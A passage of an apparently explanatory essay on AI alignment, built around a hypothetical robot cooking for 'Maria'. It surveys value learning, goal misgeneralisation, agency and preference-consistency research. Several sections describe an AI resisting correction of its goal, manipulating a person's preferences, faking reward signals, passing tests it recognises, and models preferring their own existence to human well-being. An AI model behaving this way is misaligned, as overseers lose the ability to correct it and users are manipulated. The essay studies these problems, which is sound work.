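The judgements don't all agree, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work showing that people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. A language model may have learned all these views, but something must still determine which applies to Maria. The most common view among writers could be wrong about her, and her own account might change by next week.

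The larger doubt is whether a system could learn human values accurately enough to maximise them. Common sense is enough to reject endless preparation for a feast, because the mistake is obvious. But a maximiser compares far more possibilities than people have ever written about, and in the feast example a 2 or 3 per cent weight in the wrong place turned the best policy into the worst. A system with broad knowledge of human values could plausibly learn enough to be useful to Maria and to notice when it should check with her, provided that it also acts on what it knows. That knowledge gives much less reason to think the system could write down a function that is safe to maximise without checking. Van Roy makes a similar point about King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have prevented most of the harm by asking whether Midas meant his food as well.

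## Making a learned value the system's own goal

Suppose the robot has learned a function V that describes Maria's values well. Under Premise 4, its designers can make it adopt V as its own terminal goal and keep that goal. Learning V isn't enough, since a system can know what someone values without making it its own goal. Something has to connect what the robot knows about her values to how it chooses its actions.

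### How a machine could learn a final goal

Machines routinely learn goals that serve a goal they already have. The chess program AlphaZero started with only the rules, and by playing against itself it came to treat its queen as more valuable than its knights, though it will sacrifice the queen to win the game. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2020) uses this example in *Machines learning values* to introduce a puzzle. (He isn't the Petersen who formalised Thornley's rule about trades.) AlphaZero could learn what a queen is worth because it already had the goal of winning, which gave it a way to measure its mistakes, but it is unclear what could show a system that its final goal was mistaken.

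An earlier paper, Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), states the problem as a dilemma named after David Hume. If a system changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have fallen short of some other standard, which was the real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary, like one caused by a blow to the head, and doesn't count as learning.

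In Bostrom's account, a value learner keeps the same final goal and changes only its beliefs about what that goal is. In his example, a machine's goal is to realise the values that someone has written down and put in an envelope. The machine hasn't read the description, but it can learn about the person who wrote it. Meanwhile, it has a reason not to hurt anyone, because the description probably forbids that.

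Petersen accepts this as a kind of learning and thinks people do something similar. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge gives up hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. Perhaps he acquired a new final goal, or perhaps he had always wanted to be happy and found out what happiness involved. According to specificationism, people reason about their ends by making vague ends more specific and judging each version by how well it fits with their other aims and beliefs. But a system could have very bad aims that fit together perfectly. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. So designers who rely on coherence must still give the machine good aims to start from.

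A machine that can revise its goals may also adopt goals because they are easy to satisfy. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, and compares it to deciding that one never wanted the grapes one couldn't reach. The robot might come to believe that Maria prefers soup because soup is easier to make well.

### Two goals the robot could have

Giving the robot Maria's values could mean giving it the goal of maximising *whatever Maria values*, with V as its best estimate so far, or the goal of maximising V itself. Robots with these two goals will cook the same dinners as long as V is correct and Maria doesn't change her mind.

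Suppose V is wrong. It scores soup at 8 and stew at 5, but Maria's real values are 4 for soup and 9 for stew. She sees that she is about to get soup again and opens the robot's settings to correct V.

If the robot's goal is V, letting Maria change its settings scores 5, because it will then cook stew, and stopping her scores 8, because it will cook soup. It would therefore give up anything worth less than 3 points to keep her away from the settings. It may know that she prefers stew, but her preference doesn't affect the scores under V. If the robot's goal is whatever Maria values, her attempt to correct it is evidence that V is wrong. Once the evidence convinces it of her real values, it expects to gain 5 points by letting her make the change.

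Now suppose V was right, but Maria becomes a vegetarian. The robot that maximises V keeps making fish stew. The other robot's behaviour depends on which of her values its goal refers to. If the goal refers to what she valued on the day she switched the robot on, she can correct its mistakes about what she valued then, but it will ignore her change of mind. If the goal refers to whatever she values when she sits down to eat, the robot will follow her change of mind, but it also has a reason to influence her. A robot that could talk her into loving soup, until soup was worth 10 to her, would do better than one that cooked the best meal she likes now. This is thinkful wishing again, except that the robot changes Maria's wishes instead of its estimate of them.

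Even the first kind of robot has a goal it would protect. If its designers defined "whatever Maria values" as whatever her shopping reveals, it would treat her complaints as irrelevant and resist a change to that definition, as the other robot would resist a change to V. It also has reason to accept correction only as long as it thinks it can learn something from Maria, so some designs try to preserve its uncertainty. It is still the better robot to aim for, because she can correct ordinary mistakes about dinners or medicines without it resisting. But its goal has to refer to something about Maria's mind, and it is hard to specify what.

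### What the goal refers to

Maria cares about her father's comfort and her friend Rosa's happiness. She can't observe either directly, so she infers both from what she sees and hears. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of the latent variables in people's own models of the world.

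This makes those values difficult to satisfy. Maria wants her father to actually be comfortable, so the robot should aim at his comfort instead of her estimate of it. But some things in her model may not exist. If she cared about the happiness of her mother's ghost, she would want the ghost to actually be happy, and the robot would have nothing in the world to improve.

Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of these worlds there is a genocide in an obscure place, but the person notices only if the pictures include mass graves, and such pictures would probably come from news reports. The AI may then learn that people prefer unreported genocides. If it asked people to rank its possible actions instead, they would have to predict the consequences themselves.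 Some actions might not fit into their understanding of the world at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern one.

The robot could plan with Maria's model of the world, but then it would share her mistakes. If it plans with its own, better model, that model may not contain the things she cares about. It needs a rule for identifying which things in its model, if any, correspond to the things in hers. Finding such a rule is the pointers problem, which Wentworth thinks is conceptually harder than the part of alignment that concerns values themselves.

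The same question arises about the robot's own goals. Petersen uses a philosophers' example of a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. The frog may have been after a fly, or food, or any dark moving spot, and perhaps no fact settles which. If it could also smell and hear its prey, and moved elsewhere after catching too much metal, it would be more natural to say that it was after flies. Petersen suggests rewarding a machine through several senses at once for the same reason. A machine rewarded only for seeing paperclips could tape a photograph over its camera, but one that also needed to feel the wire and hear the clips land would be harder to satisfy with a fake. This would help with a weak machine, but a more capable one might fake all the signals together. Petersen acknowledges that people have found ways round the similar mixture of rewards that evolution gave them.

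### When the system's picture of the world changes

A goal that refers to the right thing today may stop doing so when the system learns more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, so its goal no longer specifies how to score a state of the world. A goal about its own sensor readings would survive the change, but the machine could satisfy it by tampering with the sensors.

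De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state back into the old ontology and score the result. If a new state s could correspond to several old ones, its utility is an average:

U_new(s) = Σ P(old state | s) × U_old(old state)

The probabilities come from a search for two translations between the models, one in each direction. The search looks for the pair that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will sense.

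De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell when it is at either end, but it can't tell the middle places apart. It then discovers that there are five places. The method matched the two ends with the old ends and divided the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places. The right-hand end still scores 1 and everywhere else scores 0, as one would hope. But if the goal had been to stand in the second place, the middle of the new corridor would have scored about 0.5, and it is unclear whether that is right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for a large ontology.

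Value learning faces a harder case when the robot learns more about Maria herself. Suppose its goal is to maximise whatever she values, and its simple model of her has two parts, beliefs and values, which together produce everything she says and does. The goal refers to the values part. The robot then studies psychology and builds a much more accurate model, which has no part called values. The new model contains urges, habits, desires that Maria endorses when she thinks about them, and her opinions about what she values, which may change. In the evening she sets an alarm for six so she can go for a walk, but on eight mornings out of ten she switches it off and goes back to sleep, and the robot has to decide whether to get her up.

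If the robot used de Blanc's approach, it would look for whatever in the new model best matches the role "values" had in the old one, which was to help predict behaviour. At six in the morning, the urge to stay in bed predicts Maria's behaviour correctly four times out of five, so the robot could easily translate "values" as that urge, though most people would say she values the walk. It could choose the desires she endorses instead, but predictive accuracy alone is no reason to. It could also ask her which part of her should count, but she might answer differently at ten in the evening and at six in the morning.

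A robot whose goal is V doesn't have this particular problem if V scores dinners, walks and health without referring to Maria's mind. It would have a similar problem if it learned that "health" in V covers several conditions, and that improving one makes another worse. Maria could tell it what she meant, but this robot has no reason to ask her.

### Whether the world supplies shared concepts

The most hopeful reply is that good translations usually exist, because some concepts suit the world much better than others. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of mind in the same environment will end up using roughly the same concepts. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research on this idea, illustrates it with a gas in a box. Collisions between the molecules quickly magnify any uncertainty about their positions and speeds, so knowing where each one started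 soon becomes useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful, whether the predictor is a person, an alien or a superintelligence.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to translate. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each person's variable must account for the whole connection between the observations. Alice's variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

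- Mediation: for someone who knows the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the variable.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately, if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium. Once Alice knows the temperature, she learns nothing about one portion from the details of the other, and she can work out the temperature from either portion alone. The unknown bias of a die meets only the first condition if X₁ and X₂ are single rolls, because she can't work out the bias from one roll.

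If Alice's variable is natural, Bob's must contain all the information in it. Alice can work out her variable from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must account for everything they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural variables give this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so the guarantee requires that Alice's be recoverable from each. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the guarantee.

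We can apply this to Maria by letting X₁ be what she says in the evening and X₂ what she does the next morning. Her wish for her father to be free from pain may nearly meet the redundancy condition, since both her words and her actions reveal it. Her wish to go for a walk doesn't, because what she does in the morning suggests that she has no such wish. Values that depend on her mood, or on which argument she heard first, would probably fail too. The robot might still happen to understand these values correctly, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

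### The evidence for convergence

Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts converge a good deal in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Neural networks seem to contain concepts that people can recognise, and separately trained networks seem to represent things in similar ways. The last point draws on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some process images and others text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging towards.

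Other work from 2026 is less encouraging. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the growth in overall similarity. Networks still became more alike in which items they represented as most similar to a given item, but not in the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself may have removed the trend, which can happen when researchers apply it to the highest score across a network's layers. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

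*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so much of the similarity seems to come from the networks' shared design. The trained models were most alike in the stages that process the input, but they weren't similar in how they turned that input into a decision. This matters for Premise 4 because two systems could represent Maria's wishes in much the same way and still act on them differently.

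Human values may also be a harder case than gases or pictures. A commenter on *The Plan* argues that concepts such as love and humour depend on the structure of the human mind, so they may not be natural for an AI. A language model has to predict what people write about love, so it probably needs some concept of it. But the commenter adds that how people's values develop as they reflect also depends on the kind of mind they have, so a model could apply the concept as people do now and extend it quite differently later. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related argument that similarity between representations doesn't settle what they are about, and recommends studying how a system uses them in its tasks.

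Wentworth proposes finding a suitable concept inside a trained AI and redirecting the AI's search for plans towards it, so that the concept becomes the AI's goal. This would work only if the AI has a search process that developers can redirect. Wentworth also says that researchers still understand little about how networks represent the structure of their environment.

### What training leaves behind

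Developers currently reward the behaviour they want and hope that the system acquires the right goal, rather than connecting a concept to its choices by hand. The earlier example of Maria's thumbs-up button assumed that a reinforcement learner would come to seek thumbs-up. According to an influential argument in AI safety, this is not the normal result, because reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it without necessarily making the system seek the reward itself.

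Suppose Maria presses the button each time the robot clears the table. Just before each press, the robot is recognising plates and reaching for them, so training makes it more likely to do both again. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened any thought about doing so, and pressing it might change the robot into one that cared less about tables. Similarly, a person can know that heroin would be intensely rewarding without wanting to take it. There are proofs that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the system keeps trying every action, which could destroy a real robot.

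Critics accept this account of how training works but expect a different outcome. A robot that understands its situation and chooses actions by whether they will get a thumbs-up will do at least as well in training as one that chooses them by whether they will clear the table. It will do better whenever the two differ, for instance if Maria also rewards a table that only looks clean. Over time, training should therefore favour the first robot. The strength of this objection depends on how often reward and the intended task differ, and on whether the robot ever tries the actions that would reveal the difference. The original argument also applies less well to a system that learns to predict reward and plans to obtain it. It supports the claim that a trained system won't necessarily seek reward, but not that it never will.

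If two goals would earn the same reward throughout training, the reward can't determine which one the system acquires. When a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation. The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

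A 2025 experiment found that training a language model on a narrow task can change much more than its performance on that task. Researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should rule over humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the model still learned to write it. The context of the request apparently affected what kind of assistant the model became. The experiment shows that the model's dispositions changed, but it doesn't establish whether a trained network has anything as definite as a fixed goal.

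After a year of cooking Maria good dinners, her robot could have any of at least three goals: whatever she values, V, or her thumbs-up. To find out which it has, its designers need to examine how it makes decisions or test it where these goals lead to different actions. They could give it a wrong belief about her tastes and see whether it lets her correct that belief. They should do this while they can still overrule the robot. They can't rely on the result if the robot might recognise the test, because a robot that wanted to protect V could accept a small correction to avoid a larger one.

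## Which systems have goals at all

Anyone who tests Maria's robot to find out its goal assumes that it has one, and the proposal to learn Maria's values assumes that she has values to learn. Both Maria and the robot are supposed to be agents, systems whose behaviour we can explain by the goals they pursue, but researchers disagree about what makes a system an agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, with its states, its rewards and the effects of each action, but no standard model of the agent acting in it.

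### Three tests for an agent

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. If we know that Maria wants her father to take his medicine at seven, we can predict that she will be in the kitchen at half past six. Nobody could predict this from the state of her neurons. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, however, adds little to saying that it switches the heater on below 20 degrees. On this view, agency is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on what other ways we have of predicting the system.

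But a system can fit a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as any plug, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only three times out of four. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these probabilities swap. A mouse that finds out about the change and starts going left counts as an agent.

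A thermostat doesn't have goals, because it wouldn't adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, where training would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy generally no longer adapts. This matters for Premise 4, which requires the goal to belong to Maria's robot and not only to the process that trained it. The robot could meet the condition on its own if it kept updating a model of the world and planning with it.

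MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Suppose another mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. We start with a utility function that gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We then imagine cheese-seekers at every level of competence, each behaving as randomly as its level allows, and pick the one that best predicts the mouse. The score compares its predictions with those of a coin toss:

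goal-directedness = average log P(move | best-fitting cheese-seeker) − log(1/2)

This mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. Maria, who wants to go for a walk but switches off her alarm on eight mornings out of ten, would score 0.19 for the walk, but that score comes from modelling her as someone trying to avoid it.

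The score also depends on which results the researchers measure. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score for its own actions, much as Shah's twitching robot maximised a function that rewarded twitching. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. Researchers could instead score the model on some effect of that text, such as whether a program it writes passes its tests. But if they overlook the effect the model is steering towards, the score will be misleadingly low.

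One of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems is relevant to Premise 1. If the robot's decisions can affect the health of Maria's father only through dinner, the robot must score at least as high for dinner as for his health. They see this as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the result. But it also means a high score for dinner doesn't show whether dinner is an end or a means.

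The table below applies the three tests to five systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss how a thermostat, a company and a person adapt, and the other entries come from applying the definitions.

| System | Do goals help us predict it? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Does a utility function predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely, since the rule for its switch is as simple | No, unless we include its designers | Very well, for room temperature |
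| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Somewhat | Only a little within one cell's life, though its descendants may evolve | Partly, for closeness to sugar |
| Company setting a price | Yes | Yes, if it learns that its customers have changed | Often, for profit |
| Person | Yes | Usually, if someone tells them | Well for some goals and badly for others |
| Language model | Often | Often, if the change is described in its instructions | Trivially for its own text, otherwise it depends on the effect |

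A language model's weights are fixed after training, like a thermostat's wiring, but its behaviour also depends on what it reads. If someone tells it that the button marked "delete" now saves the file, it may press that button to save. This would be the kind of adaptation Kenton and colleagues mean, at least for changes that people can describe in words.

A system can pass all three tests without having one fixed goal. Maria passes them, though her goals have changed many times. The proposal also requires the robot to take one function as its terminal goal and keep it.

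### Whether a capable system needs a fixed goal

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks why so many people in AI safety expect advanced systems to have a fixed terminal goal. These people picture a machine with many general abilities, such as planning and persuasion, and a terminal goal that acts as a wrapper around them, determining how they are all used. People are far more capable than other apes, yet they don't seem to have such a wrapper. They can plan towards a goal in almost any area of life, but their goals often change, and they often welcome the change. Nostalgebraist therefore sees no reason to think that general ability requires a wrapper. The question matters because a machine with a fixed goal will resist correction, whereas one that resembled a person might have moral doubts and listen to arguments.

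The standard argument for fixed goals is that a system would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would judge the result by his present values. This argument was behind Yudkowsky's early worry that any goal would be permanently stable. But it shows only that a fixed goal would tend to last once a system had it, and nostalgebraist asks where the goal would come from.

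The main reply is that unstable goals waste effort, so a system that has them also has a reason to stabilise them. For example, a woman who becomes a werewolf at every full moon would like to chain the werewolf up while she is human, and to break the chains once she has changed. The woman and the werewolf disagree about which goal should win, but both can see that it is wasteful to keep undoing each other's work. Each would do better by making the other's goals permanently match its own, or they might agree to become a single creature that pursues a compromise.

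Suppose the robot likes an empty kitchen on weekdays and wants its big pans within reach at weekends. Each version of the robot gains 10 points from having its way but loses 3 by moving the pans to or from the cellar, which leaves 7. If keeping the pans on a high shelf all week is worth 8 points to each version, both gain by agreeing to do that. But if the weekday version cared only about the kitchen and the weekend version only about the garden, neither would gain by changing the other. The argument therefore depends on how often a system's goals compete for the same things.

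Critics of the idea that learning systems have fixed goals think training strengthens whatever dispositions did well in a particular kind of situation, producing a bundle of habits that different situations bring out. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but it gave them fear, playfulness and affection rather than a single desire to have as many descendants as possible. An agent's existing values can even give it a reason to adopt new ones. For example, someone whose ordinary views about honesty and kindness don't help her choose between charities may adopt the utilitarian rule of doing the most good, then restrict it when she notices that it would sometimes require her to steal.

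A common response is that this bundle won't last. Once a system is intelligent enough to examine itself and able to rewrite itself, it will replace its conflicting habits with something closer to a utility function to get more of what it wants. One opponent says that this assumes the conclusion, and that they wouldn't take a pill that turned them into a maximiser. This objection seems fair, because a system can stop its goals from obstructing one another without making them permanent or merging them into one function. The wedding album's owner could avoid losing money while keeping the gaps in her preferences.

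Another argument is that systems without fixed goals may deliberately build systems that have them. People would be doing this if they built a machine to learn human values and maximise them. Opponents say that nobody knows how to design a capable maximiser, and that developers can only train systems, which produces habits. But developers could have a trained system suggest plans, score each one with a fixed function, and carry out the plan with the highest score. The machine as a whole would then have a fixed goal, although the trained system's habits would still determine which plans were available.

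A machine without a fixed goal could still be dangerous. Resources are useful for almost any goal, so a machine whose goals kept shifting would have reason to keep gathering them. For the proposal to work, developers will have to build in the stability that Premise 4 requires if capable systems don't settle on fixed goals by themselves. If they do, developers will have to make sure the goal is the right one before it becomes fixed.

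### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Experiments on language models can show whether their choices fit together, as one would expect if a stable goal lay behind them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models had to reply "A" or "B", and the researchers combined the answers from both orders of the options. They then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model picks x over y is

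P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models had more definite preferences, and these formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, as Maria's three dinners did, was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems of their own, some of which put the model's existence above human well-being.

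The evidence that cycles are rare is strong, but the method is less informative about other kinds of inconsistency. A model that always replied "A" would seem indifferent between all outcomes once the researchers combined its answers from the two orders. Models also couldn't reply that two outcomes were incomparable, so a definite answer doesn't show that a model has no preferential gaps.

Later studies looked at these inconsistencies more directly. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between short-term and long-term options, and checked whether their answers changed when the options were reordered or relabelled. It also varied the scenario, for example by asking the model to choose as the head of a household. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points from one scenario to another, while others' hardly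 changed.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that adding a clearly inferior option to a menu routinely changed the odds of choosing one original option over another. If adding burnt soup to the menu made Maria's robot choose stew over soup more often, the standard model of choice, in which every dish has a fixed utility, couldn't explain it. The study also trained an open-source model to have a chosen attitude to risk, then recovered that attitude from the model's choices on menus it hadn't seen. This gives some support to Premise 4, but only for choices from a menu.

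Researchers usually treat inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the alternative that a model has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Across seven models and four tasks, this often explained the inconsistencies better. Maria's dinner choices show how several rankings can produce inconsistency. If she ranked the dishes by taste, health or ease with equal probability, she would choose stew over soup, soup over the omelette, and the omelette over stew, each two times out of three. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a cycle. A single utility function fitted to her choices would score all three dishes the same and would not show what she cared about.

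Even a consistent preference may not affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave models an open-ended task and varied only whether success would lead to an outcome the model ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake rated the work. The paper describes the result as a gap between utility and behaviour. It also cites earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. If Maria said she cared about her father's health but cooked no more carefully when it was at stake, we would doubt that it was one of her goals.

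In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models tended to prefer technical work over selling property, and explaining a concept over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, which supports Mazeika and colleagues' claim that consistency grows with capability. Some preferences, such as a liking for leisure, had no obvious source in the models' training objectives. But the proposal is about goals for the world, and someone can reliably choose one task over another without caring what the task achieves.

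### Whether stronger models act more coherently

A goal for the world has to guide a long series of actions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail at tasks in a consistent way, as they might if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose dinner should be ready at seven. One robot always serves it 20 minutes late. Another serves it 20 minutes early half the time and 20 minutes late otherwise. Both have an average squared error of 400, but the first robot's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

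They measured this on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Difficult questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but had clearly higher error-incoherence.

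Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all the questions. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning or combining several attempts made their errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues expect that capable systems working on hard tasks will more often cause something like industrial accidents than steadily pursue a goal nobody intended.

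This prediction goes further than the measurements. Variance can come from a lack of skill as well as from a lack of goals. A beginner at chess may want to win and still make a different blunder in every game, and a task that is hard for one model may be easy for the next. The results also don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, since a model can reliably prefer one task to another and then carry it out erratically. But the proposal needs both kinds of consistency. The robot has to rank outcomes by Maria's values and keep acting on that ranking through long plans, although Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as they took more actions.

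### How much the concept needs repair

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher who writes as tsvibt, thinks that these difficulties come from the concepts themselves. In *Ah Motiva 2*, he argues that when people talk about giving a machine the right values, they want to be able to specify the machine's ultimate effects on the world. He thinks no present concept of values lets them do this, so they are using the word to stand for a better concept that they expect to find later.

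Benson-Tilsen gives friendship as one example. A person notices a friend in the street sooner than an acquaintance, has habits and skills that work best in the friend's company, and remembers what they have done together. If we removed all of this and left only a warm feeling when the friend appeared, the feeling might soon fade. He concludes that human values are, at present, spread through a person's whole mind rather than held in one part that someone could copy into a machine.

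He also considers someone who values parliamentary government. She has no ranking of possible laws, because she wants a parliament to decide on them, including laws on matters nobody has thought of yet. One could work out a ranking afterwards from the parliament's decisions, but working it out in advance might require simulating all its debates. Her value is also fragile, because if a new technology gives power to people whom the parliament doesn't understand well enough to govern, they can replace the parliament without breaking any of its rules.

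In *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), Benson-Tilsen argues that researchers can't repair such concepts one at a time. To explain what it means for a machine to be corrigible, for example, they need to know what counts as a flaw, what it is to try to do something, and where the machine's self ends. Each depends on other ideas that are just as unclear. He proposes working on them together, so that progress on one helps with the rest. He presents this as the obvious thing to try but doesn't claim it will work.

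The essay *We are confused about agency* criticises the phrase in its title, which is common among researchers who share Benson-Tilsen's view. It says that economics, statistics, decision theory and computer science already explain a good deal about agency. It compares agency to biological life, which has some shared principles, such as evolution, but works through many different mechanisms that no short theory covers. The author thinks researchers should study the particular questions that matter for safety, such as how one system can reliably let another correct it, but is only about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong word.

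In the discussion that followed, Benson-Tilsen answered that biologists before Darwin also knew a great deal and still lacked the ideas they needed most. He also argued that the particular questions depend on the general one, because a machine that can rewrite itself may discard whatever made it accept correction. Researchers therefore need to know, he said, which parts of a mind would survive. The critic replied that designing one system that works predictably is often easier than understanding every possible system, and that someone who wants to understand trust shouldn't start by asking what a mind is. But the critic agreed that researchers don't yet have the concepts they need for alignment.

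A participant who took the critic's side judged which things are agents without defining the word. They counted Amazon, a person and the language model Claude as agents, considered a thermostat a very weak agent or none at all, and thought it unhelpful to ask about the membrane of a bacterium. They described agents as a loose cluster of systems that learn and plan to reach narrow targets, and thought most safety work could manage without a sharper definition. But they accepted that plans to align a machine directly with human values would probably need one, which was one reason they mostly disliked such plans.

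## What optimisation is and how it is measured

Premise 5 depends on how strongly the robot optimises its imperfect copy of Maria's values, so we need to know what optimising is and how to tell when one system does it more strongly than another. Researchers have no agreed answer, and their definitions differ even on whether a ball rolling into a valley is optimising.

### Counting bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures a result by how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good. Suppose Maria's stew has ten optional ingredients, each of which can go in or stay out, which makes 1,024 possible stews. If the robot cooks the best one, only one stew in 1,024 is at least as good, and the base-two logarithm of 1,024 gives a score of 10 bits. The fourth best stew would score 8 bits. In general,

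bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good | baseline)

The measure needs two inputs, a preference order and a baseline. The baseline is a probability distribution over what would happen without any optimisation. In this example, it treats every stew as equally likely.

Yudkowsky wanted to describe how we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If a friend drives you to the airport through a strange city, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. An outcome with many bits would be very surprising if nothing were optimising for it, so it is evidence that something is. One commenter added that a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser if any optimiser in the situation would have reached at least 100 bits, even though chance would produce that result only once in 1,024 tries.

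The preference order can't be derived from the result. Otherwise, after 30 coin tosses, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, and the sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky rules this out by requiring that the supposed goal shorten the description of what happens, much like the test that excluded the twitching robot's utility function.

### One stew with three scores

The number of bits changes with the baseline, even when the result and the preferences stay the same. The best stew scores 10 bits against a random choice of ingredients. If an ordinary cook would make it one time in four, it scores 2 bits against that baseline. If Maria would have made it herself half the time with the robot switched off, it scores 1 bit.

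Yudkowsky recognised that people judge a solution against what they find obvious, so they may be unimpressed by one that a chimpanzee could hardly find. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) raised a harder problem with choosing a baseline. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a good baseline should reflect this. But whoever chooses the baseline must then already know how difficult each task is, which is close to what they were trying to measure.

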